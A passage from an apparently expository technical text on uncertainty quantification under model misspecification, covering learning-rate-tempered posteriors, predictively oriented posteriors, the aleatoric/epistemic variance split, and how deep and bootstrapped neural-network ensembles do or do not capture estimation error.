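For the instrument, the power posterior has variance 1/(ηN). Setting η = 1/λ, or 0.44, makes this equal to the sandwich variance, so the 95% interval for the true mean has the right coverage in large samples. Jewson reviews several methods for choosing η, some of which aim for this kind of match. With many parameters, a single η usually cannot match the sandwich variance in every direction, because λ differs between directions.

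#### A case where standard Bayes fails

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, by Grünwald and van Ommen, makes a striking argument for a learning rate. They generated each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, they drew the input x uniformly between −1 and 1 and the outcome y from a normal distribution centered at 0. On tails, they set both x and y to 0. The true average of y is therefore 0 at every x.

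The experiment used polynomials of degree 0 to 50, with a prior spread over the degrees. The best-fitting distribution is the simplest one, a flat line at 0. The model is wrong only because it assumes the same noise at every x, when half of the points have no noise. Those points seem harmless because they lie exactly on the true line.

With 100 data points, the standard posterior nevertheless favoured wiggly polynomials, and its average curve swung well away from 0. In similar experiments, the posterior moved to more and more complex models as the sample grew. Grünwald and van Ommen call the cause hypercompression. Each wiggly curve gives a poor forecast, but averaging many of these forecasts can give a good one. The curves agree near x = 0 and disagree elsewhere, so the averaged forecast is correctly narrow where the noise is small and wide where it is large. The posterior therefore has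 a good log loss even though the individual curves are bad, but the average curve gives bad point predictions.

Results showing that the posterior settles near the best-fitting parameter don't rule this out, because they rest on conditions that can fail here. With a single model of fixed size, the posterior eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than a correct model would.

A learning rate η of about 0.4 repaired the fit. Grünwald and van Ommen find it with SafeBayes, a method that predicts each observation from the earlier ones and picks the η with the smallest total loss. Hypercompression makes the log loss of the averaged forecast look good, so SafeBayes uses a different loss. One version computes the log loss of each parameter value separately and averages these losses over the posterior, so the errors of bad curves cannot cancel out.

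In the supplement to their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen say that SafeBayes leaves some problems under a wrong model unsolved. Huggins and Miller object that it takes too much computing for anything but simple models and very small data sets.

#### Why the learning rate hardly affects predictions in large samples

*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) shows that the learning rate η soon stops mattering for prediction. For any η in a fixed range of positive values, the predictive distribution gets closer to the plug-in distribution as data accumulate. The proof assumes that the posterior concentrates around the best-fitting parameter, but not that the model is right.

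This happens quickly in the instrument example. With 20 readings, the 95% prediction interval covers 88% of new readings when η is 0.1 and 80% when η is 2. With 1,000 readings, both cover 81%. To reach 95%, the analyst would need η = 0.037 with 20 readings and η = 0.0004 with 2,000, so in either case all her data together would count for less than one reading.

It is therefore hard to choose η by how well it predicts. In small samples from a normal model, McLatchie and colleagues found that cross-validation mostly chose one of the extremes, either ignoring the data or using the plug-in distribution. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) concludes that, with a large training sample, a loss based on such predictions carries no information about η.

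In small samples, the learning rate η can matter for prediction. For the device that worked ten times out of ten, a uniform prior gives a success probability of (10η + 1)/(10η + 2) for the next trial. This is 6/7 for η = 0.5 and 21/22 for η = 2, so the estimated risk of failure differs by a factor of about three. McLatchie and colleagues found that η could still affect predictions of yes-or-no outcomes at 100 observations, and they warn against treating the plug-in distribution as a safe default.

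These results are consistent with Grünwald and van Ommen's. In the polynomial example, the posterior hasn't settled near the best-fitting parameter, so McLatchie and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply. A learning rate can help in that situation. When the posterior has settled near the best-fitting parameter but the model's noise is wrong, McLatchie and colleagues say that weakening the likelihood will not restore calibration.

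They mention a proposal by Wu and Martin to weaken the model a second time, when predicting. The analyst also raises the density of the new outcome to the power η and rescales it to integrate to 1. For the instrument, a normal density with variance 1 becomes one with variance 1/η. With η = 1/2.25 ≈ 0.44, the noise variance is 2.25 and the predictive variance is 2.25 × (1 + 1/20), which is exactly right. If she estimates η by 1/v, she gets the residual bootstrap's interval in its normal form, with 93% coverage. In this example, the second weakening amounts to estimating the noise variance.

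### Scoring the averaged prediction

Bayes' rule rewards parameter values for fitting the data one at a time. An analyst who cares about prediction might prefer to reward the averaged forecast, and *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* develops this idea. Let Q be a candidate posterior. The ordinary posterior is the Q that minimizes

−Σ ∫ log p(yᵢ; θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q, prior),

where the sum runs over the observations and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The predictively oriented posterior minimizes

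−Σ log ∫ p(yᵢ; θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q, prior).

As Liu and colleagues point out, the two differ only in the order of the logarithm and the integral.

Suppose there are two readings, −1.5 and 1.5, and the model is normal with standard deviation 1. Consider a Q that puts half its weight on μ = −1.5 and half on μ = 1.5. Scored one value at a time, it has an average log loss of 3.17 per reading, because each value of μ is far from one of the readings. Putting all the weight on μ = 0 gives 2.04, so the first formula prefers that. Scored as a single blended forecast, the two-value Q has a loss of 1.60, so the second formula prefers the blend. (These figures leave out the prior term.)

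As data accumulate, the predictively oriented posterior approaches the distribution Q over parameter values whose blended forecast is closest to the truth. Unlike the ordinary posterior, it collapses onto a single parameter value only if that value predicts as well as any blend.

#### The instrument again

In the instrument example, a blend of normal distributions with standard deviation 1 has variance 1 plus the variance of Q. The true readings have variance 2.25, so the limiting Q is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.25. The blended forecast then matches the true distribution exactly, with 95% coverage and no permanent loss, even though the model still uses the manual's wrong standard deviation.

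Twenty readings are enough to get most of this benefit. Suppose the analyst uses a normal prior on μ with standard deviation 10 and, to keep the calculation simple, considers only normal distributions for Q. In a typical sample, the best Q has a variance of about 1.34, and the 95% interval is x̄ ± 3.00, compared with an ideal of ±3.01. Averaged over samples, its coverage is about 94%.

The drawback is that Q no longer describes what she knows about the true mean. After 20 readings the average is uncertain by about 0.34, but Q has a standard deviation of about 1.16, which would fall only to 1.12 however many more readings she took. Q describes the readings as if the instrument's mean changed from one reading to the next, so it is unsuitable for estimating the quantity being measured.

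#### Results on real data

*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* proves that, under regularity conditions, its proposed forecast beats the standard Bayesian one in large samples whenever some mixture of the model's distributions is closer to the true distribution than any single one. If a mixture can equal the true distribution, the coverage of the proposed forecast's intervals approaches the stated probability. When the model is right, the two forecasts differ little.

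McLatchie and three co-authors used a regression with 21 coefficients to predict redshift, the stretching of light from distant objects, for about 78,000 galaxies and quasars. Redshifts have a long upper tail that the model cannot produce. At stated levels above 90%, standard Bayesian intervals contained the redshift less often than they should have, while the predictively oriented intervals came much closer to their stated coverage.

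They also suggest using Q to find out what the model lacks. They fitted a logistic curve for the chance of success at each distance to data on 5,988 golf putts. Q had two peaks for the effect of distance, which they read as a possible sign of two groups of golfers. That reading is uncertain because each outcome is a single success or failure, so the blended forecast depends only on the average chance of success at each distance. A logistic curve with the wrong shape could produce two peaks without any groups.

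Computing Q is also hard. The algorithm moves a set of interacting parameter values until they settle, and simple versions are infeasible for models with many parameters. The analyst cannot update Q using only a new observation, so the method lacks the property from which Bissiri and colleagues derived Bayes' rule.

#### When blending cannot help

If the instrument's true standard deviation is 0.5 but the manual still gives 1, every blend has a variance of at least 1, four times the true variance. The best Q puts all its weight on μ = 0, and even then the 95% interval covers more than 99.9% of readings. BayesBag and learning rates below 1 widen the forecast further, so they slightly increase this excess coverage. Estimating the standard deviation restores 95% coverage, as before.

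Blending also cannot reproduce √x, because the average of any blend Q of straight lines through the origin is itself a straight line through the origin. Spreading the slopes does widen the forecast, which covers part of the gap. With the noise variance fixed at 0.01, a normal Q with mean 1.3 and variance 0.04 lowers the permanent loss from 1.0 nats to under 0.8. But the spread adds variance in proportion to x², so it does almost nothing near x = 0, where outcomes rise much more steeply than the line.

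The test that Liu and colleagues build from the two posteriors has the same limits. It compares the forecasts of the standard and the predictively oriented posterior and treats a large difference as evidence that the model is wrong. For an instrument with less noise than the manual states, both posteriors concentrate at μ = 0, so the test misses the error, while λ = 0.25 shows it. For the exponential outcomes, λ is 1 and misses the error, but the test detects it. The two posteriors stay different because a blend that includes some larger values of μ fits the long upper tail better than any single value.

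Blending can be combined with improving the model. White and colleagues studied the spread of a contaminant through porous rock, using equations they knew were incomplete. They added a correction term and used the predictively oriented method to fit its parameters along with the physical ones. This gave better predictive uncertainty and less biased parameter estimates than standard inference.

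## What the spread of an ensemble measures and what it leaves out

The repairs in the previous section all produce a full distribution for the next observation. Many people who use ensembles do something simpler. They fit several models and report the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty. As we saw with the five numbers, the spread of bootstrap refits includes estimation error but not noise.

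### Intervals made from spread alone

Refits to the instrument readings give means with a standard deviation of about 1.5/√N, so a 95% interval made from their spread is x̄ ± 1.96 × 1.5/√N. But the error in predicting the next reading with x̄ has a standard deviation of 1.5√(1 + 1/N), so the interval extends only 1.96/√(N + 1) standard deviations of that error on each side of x̄.

| Readings | Half-width | Share of new readings covered |
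|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.66 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.29 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 5% |

More data lower the interval's coverage, because the interval narrows around the true mean while new readings scatter as widely as before. The noise standard deviation of 1.5 cancels out, so the coverage would be the same at any noise level. The manual's mistake makes no difference either, because the refitted means do not depend on the assumed standard deviation, so an analyst with a correct model would get the same poor coverage.

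### The variance split

An ensemble can include noise if each member predicts a distribution instead of a single number. Suppose member m predicts an outcome with mean μₘ and variance σₘ². The average of the members' distributions then has variance

(average of the σₘ²) + (variance of the μₘ).

The second term is the squared ensemble spread. Machine-learning researchers usually call the first term aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, define aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part and epistemic uncertainty as the part that more knowledge could reduce. They quote the example of a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% but be unsure of that figure because data are lacking.

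The formula is exact for the averaged forecast, but its two terms need not match those definitions. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, point out that the algebra involves neither learning nor the amount of data, so it cannot establish which term more data would reduce. For 20 instrument readings, bootstrap refits give an aleatoric term of 1 and an epistemic term of 0.11. The aleatoric term is the noise variance given in the manual, but the true noise variance is 2.25.

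The aleatoric term can also be positive when the data contain no noise. In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026) trained ensembles to predict molecular energies computed by a fixed quantum-chemistry method. The same arrangement of atoms always gets the same energy, so any variance the networks learn must come from their failure to fit the data. Tolloso and colleagues therefore use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" only as labels for the two terms.

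The noise term can also be too small because of how the members were trained. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined an ensemble of five networks that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot. Each network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, but the training loss is the squared error of a random draw from that distribution. For an outcome y, this loss averages

(y − μ)² + σ²,

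which is smallest at σ = 0 however noisy the data are. The log loss does not have this flaw, because it heavily penalises a forecast whose σ is too small for the errors it makes.

### Errors that all members share

Even if every member predicts the noise correctly, the spread leaves out any error the members have in common. In the example of a straight line through the origin fitted to √x, the best-fitting line is 1.2x. With 100 observations:

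| Input x | Line minus curve | Spread of bootstrap refits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | −0.21 | 0.005 |
| 0.69 | 0 | 0.019 |
| 1 | +0.20 | 0.027 |

At x = 1 the line is off by 0.2, which is more than seven times the spread of the refits. The standard deviation of the posterior draws there is even smaller, 0.017. With 10,000 observations the two spreads fall to 0.0027 and 0.0017, but the line is still off by 0.2.

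Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, show why by writing the error of member m at input x as

b(x) + δₘ(x),

where b is common to all members and δₘ differs between them. When we subtract one member's prediction from another's, b cancels, so the spread contains only the δ terms. Averaging M members divides the variance of the δ part by M but leaves b unchanged, which means that a larger ensemble doesn't help. For the spread to match the error of the ensemble's average, b must be zero and there must be no noise that the members leave out. The true outcome then behaves like one more member, and its distance from the average has variance (1 + 1/M) times the variance between members.

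Errors can also be partly shared. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses panels of J judges that score responses to prompts. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the expected disagreement is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J,

while the error of the panel's average has variance σ²[1 + (J − 1)ρ]/J. For five judges with σ² = 1 and independent errors, these are 0.8 and 0.2. At a correlation of 0.9 they are 0.08 and 0.92. Disagreement has fallen to a tenth of its former value, although the average score is now much less accurate. The judges' scores alone cannot reveal the shared error, so finding it takes some outside standard or further assumptions.

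Members may share errors because they use the same model family, the same faulty inputs or the same components. The robot networks Singh tested share most of their layers, so they can differ only in how they process the output of those layers. *ParetoEnsembles.jl* (2026) shows the effect of a shared model error in a simulation of blood clotting. The data came from a model in which six rate constants differed by 30% from the values used in fitting. An ensemble of fits, with ten other parameters free to vary, still followed the training data closely, but its 95% intervals contained the true curve at only 31–48% of time points.

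Model error does affect the spread slightly. *When precision exceeds fidelity* (2026), which deals with inference from imperfect simulators, notes that a shared misfit affects the spread when members respond to it differently. The gap between the curve and the line widens the spread of the bootstrap refits in this way, which is why they vary more than the posterior draws. This extra spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, even though the gap stays the same size as N grows.

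In *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, Swinburne and Perez (2024) build an ensemble whose spread does not shrink in this way. For each training point, they find the parameters that reproduce that point exactly and fit the rest as well as possible. If the data followed √x without noise, fitting the point at x = 1 would require a slope of 1 and fitting the point at x = 0.25 a slope of 2, however many other points there were. As with the predictively oriented posterior, the spread describes how badly the model fits rather than how uncertain the best-fitting slope is. They designed the method for models that imitate nearly deterministic simulations. With noisy data, it would also reproduce the noise in each point.

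### Model error counted as noise

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual estimates of epistemic uncertainty are "fundamentally incomplete", a claim they kept when they revised the paper in 2026. They distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

- **Approximation error** is the gap between the true distribution and the best one in the model family. For the straight line it is the permanent loss.
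- **Estimation bias** is the gap between that best distribution and the average fit over many data sets and training runs. It often comes from regularisation, which keeps a model from following its training data too closely.
- **Data uncertainty** is how much the fit varies from one data set to another.
- **Procedural uncertainty** is how much the fit varies between training runs on the same data, for instance because a neural network starts from random weights.
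- **Distributional uncertainty** arises when the cases to be predicted differ from the training cases.

Ensemble spread can include data uncertainty and procedural uncertainty, depending on how the members differ. Least squares always gives the same line for the same data, so ten fits to one data set have no spread, while the spread of bootstrap refits reflects data uncertainty. A deep ensemble consists of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights, so its spread reflects only procedural uncertainty.

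#### Their experiment

Jiménez and colleagues illustrate the argument with simulated data,

y = sin(1 / [5(x + 0.16)³]) + noise,

where the noise has standard deviation x² and x lies between 0 and 1. Below x = 0.4 there is little noise, but the curve goes through more than seven oscillations and only about 18% of the inputs fall there. Above 0.4 the curve is smooth and the noise is large. They trained deep ensembles whose members predict both a mean and a variance.

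Below 0.4 the networks failed to learn the oscillations. The ensemble's noise estimate there should have been small and its spread, which represents epistemic uncertainty, should have been large, but the noise estimate was large and the spread was small. More data reduced the spread further, and the noise estimate stayed too high.

The log loss explains the large noise estimate. Suppose a member predicts a mean f̂ where the true mean is f and the true noise variance is σ². Its expected loss, up to a constant, is

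½ log σ̂² + [σ² + (f − f̂)²] / (2σ̂²),

and the variance σ̂² that minimises this is σ² + (f − f̂)². The squared error of the mean goes straight into the noise estimate.

The analyst's single noise variance of 0.03 for the line fitted to √x was too high for the same reason. If she kept the line at 1.2x but let the variance differ between inputs, she would estimate a variance of 0.05 at x = 1, of which 0.04 comes from the gap between the line and √x. Her 95% interval there would run from about 0.76 to 1.64 and cover 99% of outcomes. The interval would be wide enough, but she would attribute nearly all of its width to irreducible noise, even though a better curve would remove four fifths of the variance.

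Jiménez and colleagues also checked the spread against the real variation between fits, which they measured by drawing 20 data sets and training ten networks on each. The figures below are averages over test inputs, with variances converted to standard deviations so that they are in the same units as the bias:

| | Spread, 100 observations | Spread, 500 observations | Bias, 100 observations | Bias, 500 observations |
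|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real variation between fits | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

With 100 observations, both ensembles had less than half the spread they should have had, even ignoring the bias. The bias was larger than the spread at both sample sizes, but by less than it appears in the published table, because that table compares a variance with a deviation.

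#### How far the argument goes

*JUCAL* (2026) accepts that an ensemble of overly simple models counts approximation error as noise, but argues that this inconsistency vanishes once the models are expressive enough. Jiménez and colleagues agree that approximation error vanishes for flexible networks, so they put more weight on estimation bias. In their flexible networks, this bias fell as data accumulated but was still present with 500 observations, so *JUCAL*'s argument is of limited use to someone with a fixed data set.

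They recommend checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. Treating the estimates as lower bounds suits deep ensembles and bootstrap ensembles, but not every method they tested. With 100 observations, two approximate Bayesian methods gave average variances of 2.1 and 4.2, while the real variance between fits was 0.041.

Another option is to estimate the missing error directly. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, also argue that bias belongs in epistemic uncertainty, and they train a second model to predict how large the first model's errors will be. The second model can detect an error that all the ensemble members share, because it learns from actual outcomes instead of the members' disagreement, but it can also be wrong.

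### Ranking inputs by spread

A spread that is much too small can still be useful if it is larger where the errors are larger. A forecaster could then use it to choose which predictions to check by hand.

There is good evidence that spread can rank predictions by their likely error. For the robot's motion 100 steps ahead, Singh found a rank correlation of 0.90 between spread and error, although only 4.6% of actual values fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the 68% expected from a correct normal forecast. Gallant and Wilson trained ten networks to predict daily river flow in 269 catchments in western Canada. Dropping the 10% of predictions with the largest spread cut the root mean squared error to 29% of its original value, compared with 14% if they had dropped the 10% with the largest actual errors. Typical errors were still about twice the spread at low predicted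 flows and four times the spread at high ones. Noise, which these networks do not predict, accounts for part of that gap.

Ranking works when the parts that the spread omits rise and fall with it, or stay constant. The expected squared error at an input x is

noise variance + (shared error)² + variance between fits,

and the spread estimates at most the last term. If noise and shared error are the same at every input, inputs with more spread have larger expected errors. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) makes a similar point about weather and climate forecasts. A model with a constant bias can still represent the differences between cases correctly, but a model that underestimates the response to a signal such as El Niño will distort them.

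If the omitted parts vary between inputs, something must make them grow with the spread. For rivers this is probably the flow itself, since high flows are harder to predict and the networks' predictions also differ more on them. Ranking the days by predicted flow alone cut the error to 35%, nearly as well as ranking them by spread, which cut it to 29%. A single network's prediction could therefore have provided much of the benefit of the spread. In a similar test on the robot, the spread was more clearly useful, ranking errors better than the number of steps ahead did.

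The straight line fitted to √x shows how ranking predictions by spread can fail. Every refitted line passes through the origin, so the spread is proportional to x. It is four times as large at x = 0.69, where the line is exactly right, as at x = 0.17, where the line is furthest below the curve. Over all inputs, the correlation between the spread and the size of the line's error is about −0.5. Checking the tenth of predictions with the most spread would still find larger errors than a random choice, because the line is also far off near x = 1. But checking the half with the most spread would find an average gap of 0.08 between line and curve, compared with 0.13 for a random half.

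#### Yes-or-no predictions

In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) replies to Jiménez and colleagues that an ensemble's spread can be trustworthy for individual predictions if the ensemble meets a condition called epistemic calibration. For example, among all inputs for which three members give probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the event must happen 70% of the time, matching the members' average. The variance of the three probabilities then equals their average squared distance from the true frequency.

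Hoarau proves that under this condition the spread adds no information about the outcome beyond the average. If three members predict 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for another group of inputs, the event must happen in 70% of those cases too. The wider spread doesn't make a wrong prediction any more likely. A forecaster trying to find probable mistakes can ignore the spread and look for averages near 0.5.

The condition also permits bias at individual inputs. If the event were certain for 70% of the inputs in a group and impossible for the rest, the group's frequency would still be 70%. Hoarau says the result complements the argument that bias makes epistemic estimates incomplete.

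Simulations in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) fit this result. They compare ways of choosing which of a classifier's decisions to review first. Ranking by disagreement alone found substantially fewer errors than ranking by the entropy of the averaged prediction, a measure of total uncertainty. Combining the two did little better than entropy alone.

Disagreement between models is still somewhat useful as a warning when nothing better is available. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), five models predicted which of two responses a reference judge would prefer. The average variance of their probabilities was 0.0100 where the ensemble contradicted the judge and 0.0057 where it agreed. Some of that difference may arise because the models' probabilities vary more when their average is near 0.5. If so, the average probability alone would have given much of the same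 warning.

Checking whether ranking predictions by spread works requires outcomes, and Gallant and Wilson point out that a forecaster knows the spread at the time of a flood but not the error. Past performance may also be a poor guide to extreme cases. In the top tenth of observed flows, dropping the 10% of predictions with the largest spread cut the error to 61% of its original value, compared with a cut to 29% over all flows. On the 603 days when a river exceeded its highest flow in the training period, errors were about 18 times the spread.

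## Resampled and retrained neural-network ensembles

Most neural-network ensembles are deep ensembles, whose members differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Because deep ensembles involve no resampling, the bootstrap theory in the earlier sections does not apply to them directly, and their popularity needs another explanation.

### Why random restarts replaced resampling

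Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) describe the usual method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Each network predicts a distribution, for example by outputting a mean and a variance, and is trained with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as the log loss. The forecaster trains about five networks from random starting weights and averages their distributions. On 20 points from a noisy cubic curve, this gave better uncertainty estimates than the spread of networks that predicted only a mean.

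Lakshminarayanan and his co-authors tried bagging as well, and it made their results worse. A bootstrap sample of N observations includes any particular one with probability

1 − (1 − 1/N)^N,

which approaches 63.2% as N grows, so each network learns from only about 63% of the distinct data points. Unlike a least-squares line, a neural network has many possible solutions, so random starting weights are enough to make its fits differ. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that random restarts reach solutions whose predictions differ more than those of models sampled around a single solution.

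Each bootstrap resample omits about 37% of the training points, but this does not fully explain the bootstrap's poor results. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for the share of distinct points and still found no benefit over simpler ensembles.

Wu and Williamson (2024) give a different explanation in *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation*. They consider Rubin's version of the bootstrap, which keeps every observation and gives each a random weight. A straight line fitted to two points passes through both whatever their weights, and the weights matter only when a third point lies off the line. Large networks often fit all their training data, as the line does with two points. Wu and Williamson prove that, under conditions on the network and its training, reweighting the data then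 leads to the same set of solutions as ordinary training.

They checked this on two sets of small images, training every network until it classified all the training images correctly and then for 1,000 more passes through the data. On the first set, ordinary ensembles classified 99.33% of the test images correctly and reweighted ones 99.17%. On the second, ordinary ensembles classified 91.52% correctly and reweighted ones 91.21%. When both kinds started from networks that had already been trained, the gaps shrank to 0.02 percentage points or less.

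*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* compares nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers and reports that giving up some accuracy in each member for more disagreement among members helped ensembles of small networks but hurt ensembles of large ones.

### Splitting disagreement into two parts

Deep ensembles leave out the variation that would come from a different data set. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, estimated how much this omission matters for classifiers.

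Mutual information measures disagreement among an ensemble's members. It is the entropy of the averaged forecast minus the average entropy of the members' forecasts, where entropy is the expected log loss of a forecast whose probabilities are correct. Suppose two members give an event probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. Their average, 0.7, has an entropy of 0.611 nats, while the members' entropies average 0.509, so the mutual information is 0.102 nats. If both members had given 0.7, it would be zero.

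For small disagreements about a yes-or-no outcome, mutual information is approximately

(variance of the members' probabilities) / [2p(1 − p)],

where p is the average probability. In the example this gives 0.04/0.42 = 0.095. When the model is right, bootstrap refits and posterior draws have the same variance in large samples, so they also have the same mutual information. Jain and Bates prove this and use it to treat the bootstrap as an estimate of Bayesian uncertainty.

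To separate the effect of the data from the effect of random training, they proceeded as follows:

1. Draw B sets of random weights for the training data, as in Rubin's bootstrap.
2. For each set of weights, train B networks with different random seeds, which control the starting weights and the order of the data.
3. Compute the mutual information among the B networks that share a set of data weights, and average it over the sets. This is the training part.
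4. Average the forecasts within each set, and compute the mutual information among the B averages. This is the resampling part.

The two parts add up to the mutual information among all B² networks. A deep ensemble estimates the training part using the original data instead of reweighted data. The ratios below come from lines fitted through the origin across the test cases. B was 4 for ImageNet and 10 for everything else.

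| Data set | Training examples | Resampling part ÷ training part | Deep ensemble ÷ training part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| ISIC (skin lesions, 2 classes) | 900 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| AG News (news articles, 4 classes) | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of a quantity that correctly estimates Bayesian uncertainty. They add that training a larger ensemble may be a better way to reduce uncertainty than collecting more data.

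### Does the theorem support deep ensembles?

The theorem assumes that some parameter value gives the true distribution, that no other value fits as well, and that training finds the best fit almost exactly. Under those assumptions, two networks trained on the same data would have almost the same parameters, so nearly all the mutual information would come from resampling rather than from randomness in training.

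The experiments found the opposite, so the theorem's conditions did not hold in them. The theorem justifies resampling, which deep ensembles omit, but it does not justify treating disagreement between random restarts as Bayesian uncertainty. Jain and Bates acknowledge that assuming a correct model with a single best parameter value is unrealistic for neural networks, but they still describe their combined estimate as asymptotically correct.

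If the model is wrong, even the mutual information from resampling can differ from the Bayesian value. In a one-parameter model with a large sample, it would be λ times the Bayesian value, where λ is the ratio of the sandwich variance to the posterior variance.

The measured ratios are also somewhat too high. Averaging ten networks leaves a tenth of the variance due to random seeds, and step 4 counts this as an effect of the data. If reweighting had no effect, the ratio in the table would be about 0.1 with ten networks per set and 0.25 with four. Subtracting these amounts leaves about 0.11 for CIFAR-10, 0.25 for ImageNet, 0.45 for ISIC and 0.32 for AG News. This correction strengthens the finding that randomness in training mattered more than reweighting.

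However, reweighting may be a poor substitute for new data. A new sample would contain images the network has never seen, whereas the bootstrap only changes the weights on old ones. Wu and Williamson's result implies that reweighting will hardly affect a network that fits its training data perfectly. This may explain only part of the small ratios, because Jain and Bates trained their CIFAR-10 networks for just 15 passes through the data, which may not have been enough to fit it perfectly.

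Studies that simulate fresh data find that more of the variation between fits comes from the data. In the simulation by Jiménez and colleagues, deep ensembles captured only the variation due to random training, so they underestimated the real variance between fits. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, trained 50 networks on the same set of simulated outcomes and another 50 on a different fresh set each. With fewer than 5,000 data points, the data caused more variation than random training did, and the variation due to the data was still significant with many more points. These were small networks predicting numbers, so the results don't contradict those of Jain and Bates, but they show that either source of variation can be larger.

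#### What a larger ensemble can reduce

The advice to train a larger ensemble also has a limit. Sluijterman and colleagues write the variance of the average of M networks as

(variance due to the data) + (variance due to training)/M.

Only the training term shrinks as M grows, because all the members learned from the same data.

If the two parts of the corrected figure for skin lesions are treated as variances and the training part is set to 1, the data part is 0.45 and a single network has a total variance of 1.45. Averaging ten networks reduces the total to 0.55. This removes most of the variance that averaging can remove, because the data part stays at 0.45 however many networks are averaged. Reducing the data part takes more data.

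The spread of a deep ensemble's members is the wrong measure of the variance of their average prediction. It includes all of the variance from random training, most of which averaging removes, and none of the variance due to the data. These errors have opposite effects and may partly cancel out, which could help explain why deep ensembles often give reasonable results.

### Bootstrapped deep ensembles

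Sluijterman and colleagues estimate the two variances separately, for networks that predict a mean and a noise variance. Doing this by brute force would mean training a whole ensemble on each of many simulated data sets. Their cheaper method repeats only the end of training:

1. Train M networks on the real data from random starting weights, and save a copy of each after 70% of its training.
2. For each network, simulate new outcomes at the training inputs from its own predicted distributions.
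3. Go back to the saved copy and repeat the last 30% of training with the simulated outcomes.
4. Estimate the variance due to the data from the squared differences between each network's predictions and those of its retrained copy. Estimate the variance due to training from the spread of the M original networks.
5. Combine the two with the formula above to get a confidence interval for the true mean. For a prediction interval, add the noise that the networks predict.

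A network that has completed most of its training will probably settle into the same solution when the outcomes change slightly, so the difference in step 4 mostly reflects the new outcomes rather than a new random start. The method requires 30% more training computation and leaves the ensemble's average prediction unchanged.

To test it, Sluijterman and colleagues needed data with a known true mean. They fitted random forests (averages of many decision trees) to eight standard data sets, treated these forests as the truth and simulated 100 new data sets from each. At each test input they measured how often an 80% interval contained its target.

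For data on the strength of concrete, the root-mean-square gap between the coverage of the new method's confidence intervals and 80%, taken over test inputs, was 16 percentage points, compared with 29 for ordinary deep ensembles and 57 for a naïve bootstrap. The gap for prediction intervals shrank less, from 12 points to 9, because most of their width comes from noise. Across the eight data sets, the new method gave better confidence intervals than deep ensembles on seven and better prediction intervals on six.

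A separate check on four of the data sets compared the sum of the two estimated variances with the total variance between networks trained on fresh outcomes. The sum was within 5% of the total on three data sets and 22% too high on the fourth. The variance due to the data was 0.6 to 0.94 times the variance due to training, well above the ratios that Jain and Bates found by reweighting.

Like the calibration bootstrap, step 2 simulates outcomes from the fitted model, so if the networks have the wrong mean or noise, the simulated outcomes repeat the error. Sluijterman and colleagues found low coverage at inputs where all the networks erred in the same direction. For Boston house prices, the new method's confidence intervals typically missed their stated coverage by 28 points, compared with 33 for deep ensembles. Non-normal noise did less damage than bias.

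### Disagreement where data are missing

Neither random restarts nor resampling guarantees that an ensemble's members will disagree on inputs unlike the training data, since nothing in that data determines what the networks predict far from it. Sluijterman and colleagues advise against using confidence intervals to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* reports that disagreement between members did not meaningfully help deep ensembles detect data from a different source, and that a single larger network could match the ensembles' advantages.

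#### Prior functions

In 2018, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed a way to create disagreement among ensemble members deliberately. Each member adds the outputs of a trainable network and a fixed network with random weights, called a prior function. Training adjusts the trainable network until the sum fits the data.

Suppose an ensemble must predict outcomes at two unrelated inputs, A and B, with plenty of data at A but none at B. Each member is the sum of a trained network and a fixed random prior function. At A, the trained network learns to compensate for the prior function, so all the members predict about the same value. At B, there is no data to make it compensate. If its output stays near zero there, each member predicts the random value of its own prior function, and the members disagree.

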